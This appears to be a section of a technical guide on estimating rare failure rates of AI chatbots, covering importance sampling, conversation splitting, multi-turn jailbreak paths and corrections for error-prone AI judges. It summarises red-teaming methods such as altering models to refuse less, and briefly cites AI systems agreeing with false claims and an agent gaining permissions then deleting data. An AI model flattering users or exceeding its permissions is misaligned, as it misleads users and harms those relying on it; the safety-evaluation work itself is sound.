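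A practical proposal can fall short of the ideal by producing too few failures or by giving them uneven weights. Yang and colleagues separate the two effects in a formula for the variance. Let r be the share of the proposal's conversations that fail, and let D be the variance of the weights among those failures, divided by the square of their mean. The standard error as a fraction of p is then

√([(1 + D)/r − 1]/n).

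The table applies this to 1,000 conversations and a true failure rate of 0.1%.

| Proposal | Share that fail (r) | Unevenness of weights (D) | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct sampling) | 0.1% | 0 | 100% |
| Even weights | 20% | 0 | 6% |
| Moderately uneven weights | 20% | 3 | 14% |
| Very uneven weights | 20% | 199 | 100% |
| Ideal | 100% | 0 | 0% |

In the fourth row, the evaluator sees 200 failures instead of one and learns no more about the failure rate.

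#### Failures that the proposal misses

An evaluator may not be able to tell from a sample that the weights are uneven. Suppose there are two kinds of failure, each with a rate of 0.05%, and the proposal raises the first to 20% but lowers the second to 0.001%. In 99% of samples of 1,000, only the first kind appears. The weights all look alike, and the evaluator reports about 0.05%, half the true rate, with a small standard error. In the other 1%, a failure of the second kind appears with a weight of 50, and the estimate jumps to about 5%. Over many samples, the estimates average out to the true rate because these rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates.

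Generating 10% of the conversations from the unmodified system, as in the defensive mixture for logged conversations, would cap every weight at 10. This would prevent extreme estimates, but the second kind of failure would still be missing from about 94% of samples because neither part of the mixture is likely to produce it.

### Weights over many turns

The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of its messages, each given everything before it. With uₜ for the user's message in turn t and sₜ for the system's reply, the weight is

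w = ∏ₜ [P(uₜ | past)/Q(uₜ | past)] × [P(sₜ | past, uₜ)/Q(sₜ | past, uₜ)].

An evaluator who changes only the system can leave out the user's ratios, which all equal 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for this case. If only the simulated user changes, the system's ratios all equal 1 instead, so the evaluator does not need the system's token probabilities, which companies often keep private.

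The weights average 1 under the proposal, provided it can produce every conversation that the target can. The effective sample size is then roughly n divided by the average squared weight. If the squared weight for each turn averages s regardless of earlier turns, the squared weight for a conversation of T turns averages sᵀ.

| Average squared weight per turn | Average over 20 turns | Effective sample size of 10,000 conversations |
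|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.7 | 3,800 |
| 1.1 | 6.7 | 1,500 |
| 1.2 | 38 | 260 |
| 1.5 | 3,325 | 3 |

Moderate changes in the system's behavior are enough to reach these values. Suppose the unmodified system agrees with a user's false claim in 10% of turns. A proposal that raises this rate to 23% has an average squared weight of about 1.1 per turn, and one that raises it to 45% has about 1.5.

These losses apply to a general average, such as average reply length. The variance of a failure estimate depends on the weights of the conversations that fail, because the others contribute zero. Suppose a five-turn conversation fails only if the system agrees with a false claim in every turn. The failure rate is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Under the 45% proposal, 1.8% of conversations fail, all with the same weight. With 10,000 conversations, the relative standard error is 7%, compared with 316% for direct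 sampling. For a general average, the same 10,000 conversations give only about the precision of 1,300 sampled directly.

In longer conversations, the failures will usually have uneven weights too. The evaluator can limit this in two ways:

- Leave out the ratios for all turns after the first failure. They average 1 given everything up to the failure, so omitting them causes no bias and removes noise.
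- Change only the turns that matter most. With an average squared weight of 1.5 in three turns and no change in the other 17, 10,000 conversations are worth about 3,000 for a general average instead of three.

### Making the system more likely to fail

Angell and colleagues estimated how often a model gives a harmful reply to a fixed query. They first generated 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests by direct sampling, using five open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled replies was harmful for 74% of the requests.

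For the proposal distribution, they used a version of the same model altered to refuse less often. If the alteration is too strong, the altered model produces harmful replies that the original would hardly ever write, and the importance weights become very uneven. They therefore blended the altered model's token probabilities with the original's and switched back to the original partway through each reply. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of the alteration, the blend and the switching point.

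The estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For a probability of about one in 10,000, 500 replies were enough, whereas 500 direct replies would have a 5% chance of containing a harmful one. But the comparison left out requests with no harmful reply among the 10,000 direct ones, so it gives little evidence about much rarer failures. Angell and colleagues also report one estimate of 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check by direct sampling. That estimate could be far too low if the proposal missed a common way of failing. Blending at every token gives every reply some chance of being sampled, but a reply's total weight can still be large because the caps for the individual tokens multiply.

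#### Training a proposal

Yang and colleagues instead trained a copy of the model to make a chosen event more likely. They penalized the copy for moving too far from the original, which kept the importance weights stable, and adjusted the strength of the penalty during training according to the effective sample size. The training required no examples of the event, which can be almost impossible to find when the event is very rare.

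It did require a signal that increases as the event gets closer. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that first gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. A signal based only on the delete command would waste some samples on harmless attempts made without the permissions. A signal that missed some routes to the deletion would be worse, because the proposal might then almost never sample them. In a conversation, an evaluator could use any sign of agreement with a false belief as a broad signal and let the judge decide which conversations are failures.

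Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. For the simplest events, which depended on particular tokens appearing, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling when the probability was below one in 10 million, even counting the compute used for training. But an estimate from 128 samples could be off by a factor of about 16 and still fall within their 95% error range. That is precise enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but not to compare two similar versions of a system.

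### Making the inputs riskier

The evaluator can also leave the system unchanged and look for inputs on which it fails. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* does this with templates for maths problems, which have blanks for names and numbers. Each of the nine templates had about 100,000 versions, all equally likely under the target distribution. Failures were concentrated in a few values. In one template, 86% of a model's errors occurred when a particular blank contained the number 1.

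The *cross-entropy method* finds such values automatically:

1. Draw a batch of questions from the current proposal, which starts out uniform.
2. Keep the questions that the model gets wrong, with their likelihood ratios as weights.
3. For each blank, calculate the weighted share of errors that had each value.
4. Move the proposal a tenth of the way towards those shares, and repeat.

After ten rounds, the evaluator mixes in some uniform draws and computes the weighted failure rate.

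The number of questions needed for an interval of a given width fell by a factor of about 1 to 156, and by more than 2 in most cases. The largest reduction was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where a question counted as a failure if most of its 16 answers were wrong. With four answers per question, the factor on the same template was only 1.06. Majority voting removes random errors and leaves those caused by particular inputs, which are the errors this method can find. The count treats each question as one run regardless of how many answers it takes, so both methods actually needed up to 24 times as many runs.

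These gains are probably optimistic for a new evaluation, because they come from the best of the many combinations of batch size and sample size tried. The method also needs enough failures to learn from. In the worked population, where 0.164% of conversations fail, a first batch of 500 would contain no failures 44% of the time, leaving the proposal uniform.

Still, the approach suits conversations well. The blanks could be the topic, the user's mood and what the user wants. If the proposal changes only the scenario, and the simulated user and the system behave normally once the conversation begins, every turn-by-turn ratio equals 1. The weight is then the scenario's probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal, and it does not grow with the number of turns.

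### Copying promising conversations

The evaluator can also run many conversations for a few turns, copy the ones that seem to be heading for failure, and continue each copy separately. This leaves the user, the system and the scenarios unchanged. Copies of the same conversation soon diverge because the replies are partly random. To keep the estimate unbiased, the evaluator divides the original conversation's weight among its copies.

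Suppose each conversation has 15 turns, split into three equal stages. By the end of the first stage, 10% of conversations have shown a warning sign, such as the system accepting a false claim. Of those, 10% show a second, more serious sign by the end of the second stage, and 5% of the conversations that show both signs fail in the third. The overall failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05%.

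The evaluator starts 1,000 conversations, and on average 100 reach the first sign. Copying each of these ten times gives 1,000 partial conversations for the second stage. Repeating the process gives another 1,000 for the third.

| Stage | Partial conversations | Chance of passing | Expected to pass | Weight of each, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 1/10 |
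| 3 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 1/100 |

The 50 failures count as half a failure among 1,000 starting conversations, which gives the correct 0.05%. The estimate also equals the product of the three observed shares. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same product for a related method, *multilevel splitting*.

If the stages behave independently, their relative variances approximately add up:

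√((0.9/0.1 + 0.9/0.1 + 0.95/0.05)/1,000) = 19%.

Direct sampling of 1,000 full conversations also takes 3,000 stages, but its relative standard error is 141%. It would need about 54,000 conversations to match the 19%.

This idealised result assumes that every conversation showing a warning sign is equally likely to go on to fail. Suppose instead that only one in ten of the conversations that pass the first stage can reach the second sign, and that those always do. The average is the same, but the estimate now depends on the roughly ten such conversations among the first 1,000, and its relative error rises to about 34%.

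The example also assumes that every failure is preceded by a warning sign. If 20% of failures come without one and the evaluator drops every conversation that doesn't show one, the estimate will be 20% too low. The evaluator can fix this by continuing a few of the conversations without warning signs and giving them larger weights, much like giving every conversation a minimum chance of continuing.

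The number of failures overstates how useful copying is for behaviour coverage, as it does with repeated runs of one opening. In the idealised example, the 50 failures come from only about 34 of the original conversations.

#### Weighted Ensemble

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a more flexible version to single replies. The method sorts partial replies into groups at regular checkpoints and gives every group about the same number of copies. Suppose 98 of 100 equally weighted replies are in an ordinary group and two are in a promising one. After reallocation, each group has 50 replies. Each reply carries 1.96% of the total weight in the ordinary group and 0.04% in the promising one. Ordinary replies remain in the sample, so a failure among them can still count.

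The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, but its precision depends on the grouping. Liu, Didier and colleagues tested this on toxic endings to children's stories, which a small model produced about 1.24 times in 100,000. They ran each method 40 times, with 14,336 replies per run. The last column compares each method's variance with that of direct sampling with the same number of replies.

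| Grouping | Average estimate per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Gain over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's internal state, then a toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.16 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 1.86 | 4.8 | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.14 | 7.0 | 0.18 |

The average in the first row is only 4% too high, but a single run is far less accurate because the standard deviation across runs is larger than the rate itself. Grouping by toxicity throughout was worse than not copying at all, because stories that end badly often start innocently. An evaluator who copies conversations according to how bad they look so far could easily make the same mistake. The model's internal state was a better early predictor of a bad ending.

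Liu, Didier and colleagues also ran the method of Angell and colleagues on this task. Its standard deviation was 3.7, compared with about 2.9 for direct sampling, which implies that it was less precise. This shows that a proposal that works for one failure may not work for another, but it does not refute the 10- to 20-fold saving on harmful requests, since the model, the event and the implementation were different.

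Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. In another test, Liu, Didier and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after generating the replies, which raised the true failure rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. One version of Weighted Ensemble estimated 28.5 from the same replies. The altered-model method estimated 12.1, because its proposal concentrated on the most toxic replies and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted as failures. A safety team that expects to revise its definition should therefore avoid a narrowly targeted proposal, or generate a new sample after each revision.

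### Extrapolating from a weaker model

Logit path extrapolation, introduced in May 2026, does not use importance weights. It blends the token scores of the original model with those of a less safe version and measures the failure rate at several blends where failures are common. The logarithm of the failure rate tends to fall in a straight line as the blend approaches the original model, so the evaluator can extend the line to estimate the original model's failure rate. If the rate is 10% when the original contributes 40% of the blend, 1% at 60%, and 0.1% at 80%, the estimate for the original is 0.01%.

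In a test on the model Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than direct sampling, and it outperformed importance sampling. The task was to identify which harmful requests, among those with no failures in 100 runs, would fail at least once in 100,000. The test therefore measured how well the method ranks requests, not how accurately it estimates their failure rates.

The straight line is an empirical pattern and is not guaranteed to hold. If the less safe version tends to fail in one way and the original in another, the line may give the rate of the wrong kind of failure. Unlike the weighted estimates, an estimate from the line does not average out to the true rate over many repetitions. The method takes few resources and is useful for deciding which conversations to examine more closely, but it is poor support for a published failure rate.

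### Scoring estimates of rare events

Common measures of error rank these methods differently. An estimate of zero for a true rate of one in a million has a tiny squared error, even though it could lead a developer to ignore the problem. Measures based on the logarithm of the estimate avoid this, but they become infinite when the estimate is zero.

Parulekar and Liu propose a score that is always finite and has an adjustable penalty for estimates that are too low. For a true rate q and an estimate x, the penalty is

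∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = x.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite at zero. With ε close to zero, α = 1.5 penalises a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate equally, while α = 2 penalises the underestimate nearly five times as heavily as the overestimate. At α = 0, the score is half the squared error, which penalises the overestimate 100 times as heavily as the underestimate. Under all three settings, reporting the true rate gives the lowest penalty on average.

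They used the score to compare methods on very small models and single-token events. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their splitting method beat the strongest alternative on two of three models and nearly tied it on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, a method from Wu and Hilton that tends to overestimate could perform better.

Weighted estimates can be unbiased and still be too low in nearly every run. A safety team that runs an evaluation once should therefore care more about how often the estimate is far too low than about its average over many hypothetical runs.

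### A failure rate for which users?

Importance weighting corrects results back to the target distribution, so an evaluator who generates conversations must first decide which users that distribution contains.

Suppose a system fails in 5% of conversations with users who keep pushing after a refusal and in 0.02% of conversations with everyone else. If 0.1% of users are persistent, the overall failure rate is 0.025%. If 1% are, it is 0.07%, and if 10% are, it is 0.52%, about twenty times the first figure, even though the system is the same. It therefore helps to report the rate for each type of user and the assumed mixture, so that others can recalculate the total when better data arrive.

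Small differences in wording can also change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewrite. An estimate for one wording may therefore be far from the risk when people ask for the same thing in their own words.

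#### Prompts from random numbers

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) defines a distribution of prompts that anyone can reproduce. The method turns a list of random numbers into a prompt by selecting tokens from another model's vocabulary. It then changes the numbers in small steps and keeps the prompts that lead to more extreme behaviour. The estimated probability is again the product of the fractions from each stage. If two stages each keep the top 10% and 30 of the last 100 prompts reach the threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%.

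The method needs only the system's replies. Eshra and colleagues used it on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. They tested all 12 for very long replies and ten for endless repetition. The results depended substantially on which model supplied the vocabulary. They describe the probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often these behaviours occur in real use.

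#### Conversations as paths on a graph

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, define distributions over whole conversations. Their framework, C3LLM, starts with a harmful goal and about 100 less harmful queries related to it. These form a graph in which lines connect queries with similar meanings, and a conversation is a sequence of queries from the graph. Wang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the sequence:

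- picking queries at random, sometimes with added text meant to defeat the safety training
- following a path along the lines
- following a path that must end close to the harmful goal
- moving closer to the goal after the system answers and further away after it refuses.

For each goal and method, a sample of 50 sequences gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a catastrophic reply. The table shows the median interval limits for cybercrime goals.

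| Model | Random with added text | Path | Path ending near the goal | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–11% | 0–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |

The random method was the most dangerous for DeepSeek-R1 and the least dangerous for Claude Sonnet 4. Each model's failure rate therefore depends on the method, even with the same queries and judge.

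Wang and colleagues sample directly from each distribution, without likelihood ratios, so the intervals are valid but wide. Even with no failures in 50 sequences, the upper limit is 7.1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 sequences per goal, all without a failure. The framework can show that a model is unsafe under a stated kind of pressure, but 50 sequences are too few to show that failures are rare.

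### What conversations need

C3LLM is the only one of these methods that its developers tested on multi-turn conversations, and it does not use weighting. The cross-entropy results come from single maths questions, and Wu and Hilton, like Parulekar and Liu, studied single tokens. Angell, Yang, Liu and their colleagues estimated the risk of single replies to fixed prompts, while Eshra and colleagues varied the prompt but looked at one reply to each. The large savings may not carry over to 20-turn conversations, where small differences between the target and the proposal can multiply over many more turns.

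What the evaluator has to record depends on what they change.

| What the evaluator changes | What they must know | Does the weight multiply over turns? |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of opening scenarios | Each scenario's probability under both mixes | No |
| Simulated user's messages | Each message's probability under both versions of the user | Yes, in the changed turns |
| System's replies | Each reply's probability under both versions of the system | Yes, in the changed turns |
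| Number of copies of partial conversations | How the weight passes to the copies | No |

The probabilities of a simulated user's messages can be hard to obtain. A commercial model that plays the user may not provide them. Even if it does, they will be wrong if the simulator discards drafts that sound unnatural and tries again, because this makes some messages more likely than their recorded probabilities. If the user's chance of leaving differs between the target and the proposal, the evaluator needs that probability too. When the same simulator plays the user under both, its probabilities cancel, so the evaluator does not need them.

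The system's probabilities must reflect the settings used to generate the text. Many systems never choose very unlikely tokens, and if the proposal excludes a token that the target allows, weighting cannot correct for the missing replies. Angell and colleagues point out that if a model reasons before it answers, the ratio has to include the reasoning as well as the answer. Reasoning can be much longer than the answer, so including it can make the weights more uneven.

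For most evaluators, changing the mix of scenarios is the best place to start. It works with any system, keeps the weights simple, and leaves each conversation as realistic as the simulator can make it. Evaluators can also copy conversations that seem likely to end in failure, when failures build up gradually and the warning signs are reliable. Altering the system itself makes most sense for the rarest failures, and only after the evaluator has checked the proposal on a failure common enough to measure directly.

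## When the judge is wrong

The designs in the earlier sections assume that the judge is always right. Their weights correct for how the evaluator selected conversations, but not for the judge's mistakes in evaluating them. If those mistakes tend to be in one direction, a larger or better-chosen sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias they cause.

The judge's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of failures it flags. Its *false-flag rate*, f, is the share of harmless conversations it flags.

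### False flags at low failure rates

With a true failure rate of p, the share of conversations that the judge flags is on average

sp + f(1 − p).

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-flag rate of 0.5%. If this judge read the whole log in the worked population, it would flag 148 of the 164 failures and 499 of the 99,836 harmless conversations. The evaluator would report a failure rate of 0.65% instead of the true 0.164%, and only 23% of the flags would be right.

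Dobi and colleagues show why a judge's mistakes matter more when failures are rare. As a fraction of the true rate p, the error is f/p − (1 − s + f). With this judge, missed failures can lower the estimate by at most 10%, but the false-flag term, f/p, grows without limit as failures become rarer. The two kinds of mistake cancel at a failure rate of 4.8%, and below that the reported rate is too high. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a false-flag rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong.

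Uneven sampling makes the problem harder to notice. The table shows what happens on average with 1,000 judgements under Neyman allocation.

| Group | Judged | True flags | False flags | Weight of each flag | Added by false flags (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 675 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 141 | 0.475 |
| Medium | 225 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 20 | 0.022 |
| High | 100 | 18.0 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.002 |

Most of the false flags in this sample are in the low group, where each counts 141 times, so the average estimate is still 0.65% even though four in five flags are right. A quick look through the flags would therefore be falsely reassuring. The standard error also rises from 0.063 to 0.27 percentage points, because false flags make outcomes in the low group vary far more than was assumed in the allocation. This is slightly more than the 0.25 of a uniform sample with the same judge.

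When results look suspicious, Pinterest has experts recheck the flags that affect the estimate most. Here, rechecking the three or four flags from the low group would bring the average estimate down to 0.17%.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the evaluator knows s and f, they can solve the formula for the flagged share to get the failure rate:

p = (flagged share − f)/(s − f).

This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, named after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. For the judge above it gives (0.647% − 0.5%)/(90% − 0.5%) = 0.164%, which is correct. But it subtracts two similar numbers, so a small error in f has a large effect on the result.

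| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-flag rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% (both correct) | 0.164% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 0.185% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.148% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 0.275% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 0.052% |
| 90% | 0.7% | −0.060% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the uncertainty of the corrected rate. If experts have labelled m₀ harmless conversations and m₁ failures to measure the judge's error rates, and the judge has labelled n others and flagged a share q, the standard error is approximately

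√(q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁)/(s − f).

When p is small, the factor p² makes the last term very small, so the evaluator needs few known failures but a great many harmless conversations. With 1,000 harmless conversations, the standard error is at least 0.25 percentage points, however many conversations the judge labels. Reducing it to a tenth of the failure rate would take about 230,000 harmless conversations, more than the whole log contains.

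Lee and colleagues also ask when the correction is better than using the expert labels directly. In the worked population, 1,000 expert labels on a uniform sample give a standard error of 0.128 points, half that of the corrected judge. The corrected judge would have the smaller error only if its false-flag rate were below about 0.12%. A judge that is right 99% of the time on both failures and harmless conversations helps only when the failure rate is above about 1%. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges. None was accurate enough to improve on the expert labels on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, though one was on an easier benchmark.

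### Measured judge quality

Error rates have to come from comparing the judge with people, and the usual summary, percentage agreement, says little about rare failures. A judge that never flags anything agrees with the truth on 99.84% of the worked population. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends chance-corrected measures because raw agreement is inflated when judges call nearly everything safe. But kappa also depends on how common failures are. The judge with 90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false-flag rate has a kappa of 0.36 on the worked population and 0.90 on a test set where half the conversations are failures.

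To check the AI judge in their study of repeated prompts, one of Broadwater and Broadwater scored the responses without seeing the judge's labels. The judge flagged 76.0% of the responses that the human scorer flagged, and the scorer agreed with 81.1% of the judge's flags. Other studies have checked judges on longer exchanges. *DailySafe* (2026) covers everyday conversations with text and images, and *MHSafeEval* (2026) covers counselling. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared an AI judge with clinicians on simulated conversations of up to 20 turns. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two people and a model turn by turn, and *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) compares AI judges with each other.

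| Study | Sample | Raw agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadwater and Broadwater | 200 single responses | 80.0% | 0.598 |
| *DailySafe*, safety | 300 conversations | 89.7% | not given |
| *MHSafeEval* | 86–91 interactions | 78–87% | 0.33–0.39 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 90 conversations, five ratings each | not shown | 0.81 |
| *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, harmful advice | 1,136 turns | not shown | 0.13–0.20 |
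| *Hy-MultiTurn*, between AI judges | 77,481 decisions | 94.1% | 0.835 |

The clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues agreed with each other at 0.77, so the AI judge matched their consensus about as well as they matched one another. They had trained together and used a form with 30 specific items. For "harmful advice" in delusional conversations, even the two human raters rarely agreed. When one marked a passage as harmful advice, the other often marked it as a different problem, such as reinforcing a delusion. A precise definition of failure probably matters as much as the choice of judge.

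AI judges can agree and still be wrong, since they may share mistakes. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, one judge was 3 to 4 percentage points more lenient than the others, although all of them ranked the tested systems almost identically. Such judges are good enough for choosing between systems, but they can't measure a failure rate of 0.164%, because the difference in leniency is many times larger than the rate itself.

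#### Pinterest's expert-labelled set

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a more permanent arrangement, in which subject-matter experts label a "golden set" of content and Pinterest scores every other labeller, human or AI, against it. The framework separates reliability (whether labellers agree with each other) from correctness (whether they agree with the experts). Labellers who are reliable but often incorrect have probably misunderstood the policy in the same way.

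The golden set for adult content is roughly balanced between violations and other material. Pinterest does not publish the set's size, and reports results only relative to a single non-expert reviewer. With one prompt, GPT-5's sensitivity was 13.5 percentage points higher than the reviewer's, but its false-flag rate was 16.5 points higher. With a prompt written to minimise false flags, its sensitivity was 10.3 points lower than the reviewer's and its false-flag rate was 0.5 points lower. The second prompt is better for estimating a very low rate.

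Pinterest regularly tests the AI labeller on newly added items to see whether changing content has made it less accurate. It also reruns the same model and prompt on an old version of the set. Since nothing in that test should have changed, a different score points to a technical fault.

### Error rates that do not carry over

A balanced test set makes a judge's flags look far more trustworthy than they are in real use. If half the conversations were failures and half were harmless, more than 99% of the example judge's flags would be right, compared with 23% on the log.

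The false-flag rate can also change, because test sets tend to contain harmless items that look like failures. Broadwater and Broadwater's figures imply that the judge wrongly flagged 17 of 104 harmless responses, or 16%. But in the main experiment the same judge flagged only 0.63% of Gemma's responses, so its false-flag rate there must have been far lower. Using 16% in the Rogan–Gladen formula would give Gemma a failure rate of −26%.

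Sampling by risk group causes the same problem. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless conversations in the low group, 4% in the medium group and 10% in the high group. The average error rate over the log is still 0.5%, but in a Neyman sample it is 1.9% because the sample contains so many risky conversations. Dobi and colleagues therefore measure error rates on a random part of the main sample and apply the sampling weights, which would recover the 0.5% in this example.

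A correct average becomes wrong when the mix of conversations changes. This would happen if the medium and high groups doubled in size next month, even if the failure rate and the judge's error rates within each group stayed the same.

| Method | Estimate for next month |
|---|---|
| Share of conversations flagged | 0.98% |
| Rogan–Gladen with this month's error rates | 0.54% |
| This month's failure rates among flagged and unflagged conversations | 0.24% |
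| The same, calculated separately in each risk group | 0.31% |
| True failure rate | 0.31% |

The fourth row is a simple case of *multicalibration*, which requires predictions to be right on average within many groups, not just overall. Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026) prove in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* that multicalibration is enough for an unbiased estimate when only the mix of cases changes. It substantially reduced bias when they estimated employment across US states and classified political texts from four countries. But the expert-labelled data have to cover the features that may change. A judge calibrated on English conversations about health could still be wrong about Spanish conversations about money.

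Lee and colleagues seem to contradict this, concluding that Rogan–Gladen remains reliable when conditions change, while its competitors do not. But they assume that the failure rate changes and the judge's error rates stay the same, whereas Linder and colleagues consider a change in the mix of cases, which can alter those error rates. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) explains that each method is unbiased only if the quantity it relies on stays stable. Multicalibration suits an influx of new users with different topics. If an update makes the system fail less often on the same topics, Rogan–Gladen within each group is easier to defend, provided the judge is equally accurate on the new system's replies.

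### Two-stage judging

The evaluator can avoid relying on old error rates by having experts recheck part of the current sample. A cheap judge labels every sampled conversation. An expert then rechecks all the flagged ones and a random share, c, of the rest. Each confirmed flag counts once, and each failure found among the unflagged conversations counts 1/c times. If some conversations were more likely to be sampled than others, the evaluator also multiplies each count by that conversation's sampling weight.

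This is a special case of the prediction-plus-correction estimator, and it is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the expert is right. In the worked population, the expert finds one failure for every 4.4 flagged conversations but only one for every 6,000 or so unflagged ones. If the expert skipped the unflagged ones, though, the evaluator would learn nothing about the failures the judge misses.

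#### More conversations or better labels

Suppose a cheap judgement costs $0.05, an expert one costs $5, and the budget is $5,000. For a uniform sample of n conversations, the standard error is

√((sp + (1 − s)p/c − p²)/n).

The trade-off is the same as in choosing how many generated conversations to continue past turn 5, and the best value is approximately

c = √((failures missed/failures caught) × (first-stage cost/expert cost)),

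where the first-stage cost is the average cost per conversation of the cheap judgement and of rechecking any flag. Here it is about 8 cents, so c = √(0.1/0.9 × 0.082/5), or 4.3%.

| Design ($5,000) | Cheap judgements | Expert judgements | Failures confirmed | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only, uniform | 0 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.128 |
| Experts only, Neyman | 0 | 1,000 | 22 | 0.063 |
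| Two stages, c = 1% | 37,900 | 620 | 56 | 0.069 |
| Two stages, c = 4.3% | 16,900 | 830 | 25 | 0.056 |
| Two stages, c = 20% | 4,600 | 950 | 7 | 0.070 |
| Two stages, with risk groups | 14,500 | 860 | 112 | 0.030 |

The exact value of c matters little. Combining two-stage judging with risk groups gives half the standard error of either method alone. The last row assumes that the cheap judge is equally accurate in every group and that 4%, 5% and 18% of unflagged conversations in the low, medium and high groups are rechecked. For the same $5,000, the cheap judge alone could label the whole log, which would eliminate sampling error but leave the estimate wrong by 0.48 points.

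Two-stage estimates share the weakness of other designs with large weights. At c = 4.3%, the expert rechecks about 720 unflagged conversations in each evaluation and finds a missed failure in only one in nine evaluations. By the rule of three, 720 clean rechecks are compatible with failures in up to 0.42% of unflagged conversations, so they can't rule out that the judge missed more failures than it caught.

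Another way to get better labels is to take the majority vote of three cheap judgements. If their mistakes were independent, this would cut the false-flag rate from 0.5% to 0.0075%, and the uncorrected estimate would be 0.17%. The improvement with real judges is probably much smaller. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, the majority vote of three AI labellers had the same false-flag rate as the best individual models, which suggests that the labellers make many of the same mistakes.

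### Harm spread over many turns

A judge can see some failures only by comparing one turn with another. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) gives the example of a customer who has dairy products in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy, and then tells an AI ordering agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge who reads only the agent's last, polite reply will see nothing wrong.

One study compared an ordering agent's built-in quality check with human review of whole transcripts. The check caught two of nine recurring problems in one batch (95% interval 6–55%) and none of 23 defects in another. It did better on problems visible in a single turn, such as a reply in the wrong language, than on those that required remembering the cart or an earlier proposal. When a check flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the failure rate is zero or negative, however many failures there are.

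But these figures are weak evidence that AI judges cannot detect such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125. The scoring form had no category for most of these suspected bugs, and the software that decided whether a conversation passed did not use the judge's scores. The study also covers only one company's agent, and its test conversations overrepresent difficult cases.

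People miss these failures too. When two annotators independently read 80 of the conversations, one found 15 with defects and the other found nine. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had overlooked a real defect. Two-stage judging treats the expert as always right, so if experts overlook failures, its estimates will be too low.

Evidence from mental-health conversations is more encouraging. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), an automated system and clinical annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether a conversation contained risk, though performance may have declined in the few conversations of 19 or more turns. They agreed less on when the risk began. Even the annotators agreed with each other on the starting turn in only 61.3% of the conversations where at least two of them saw a risk. Evaluators should therefore expect labels for time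 to failure to be much noisier than labels for whether a failure occurred.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) also reports that average scores for separate turns closely tracked scores for whole conversations. But an average can hide the few conversations where context changes the meaning, and those may be the ones that matter. An evaluator can look for them by having experts recheck a larger share of the long conversations that the judge did not flag, and weighting any failures they find to account for the heavier sampling.
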